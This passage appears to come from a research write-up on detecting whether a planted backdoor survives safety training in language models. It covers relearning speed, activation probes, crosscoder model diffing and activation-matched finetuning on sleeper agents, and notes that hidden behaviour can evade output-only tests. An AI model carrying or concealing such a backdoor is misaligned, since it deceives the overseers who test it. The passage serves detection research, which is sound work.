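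Relearning speed is most useful once the exception has disappeared from the output. In the last row of the table, the newsletter's margin is −1, whereas a model with no trace of either cue would have a margin of −3. If both models then train on the newsletter, the one in the table needs only about 40% as many steps to reach a tie. Near misses would not work for this test, because the remaining weight belongs to the exact cue. Fast relearning is good evidence that something survived, but Luo and colleagues' results show that slow relearning does not prove erasure. The return of the backdoor in the pirate models is a particularly clear sign of survival, because the training that brought it back taught them only to talk normally.

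Researchers can probe the network's activations for the exception. The simplest probe is a small classifier trained to tell from the activations whether the text contains the exact cue. Its success alone is weak evidence that the exception remains, since any language model will represent the difference between a passage that mentions green gloss and one that does not. Researchers therefore also need to probe a model that received the same adversarial training but never saw the newsletter.

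Another method compares a model's internal features at different stages of training. *Replication crosscoder based stage wise model diffing* applied it to a 33-million-parameter sleeper agent. Features that changed strongly with both the new training data and the change in model were often relevant to the backdoor. After training on near misses, a researcher could check whether such features still respond to the exact cue, then patch them to test whether they still affect the output.

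A hidden behaviour can also leave an internal trace when the model's output looks normal. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a detection method on a sleeper agent based on Llama 2 7B. The method ranked a group of prompts related in meaning to the trigger above all others. None of those prompts set off the behaviour, so a test of the model's answers would not have flagged them.
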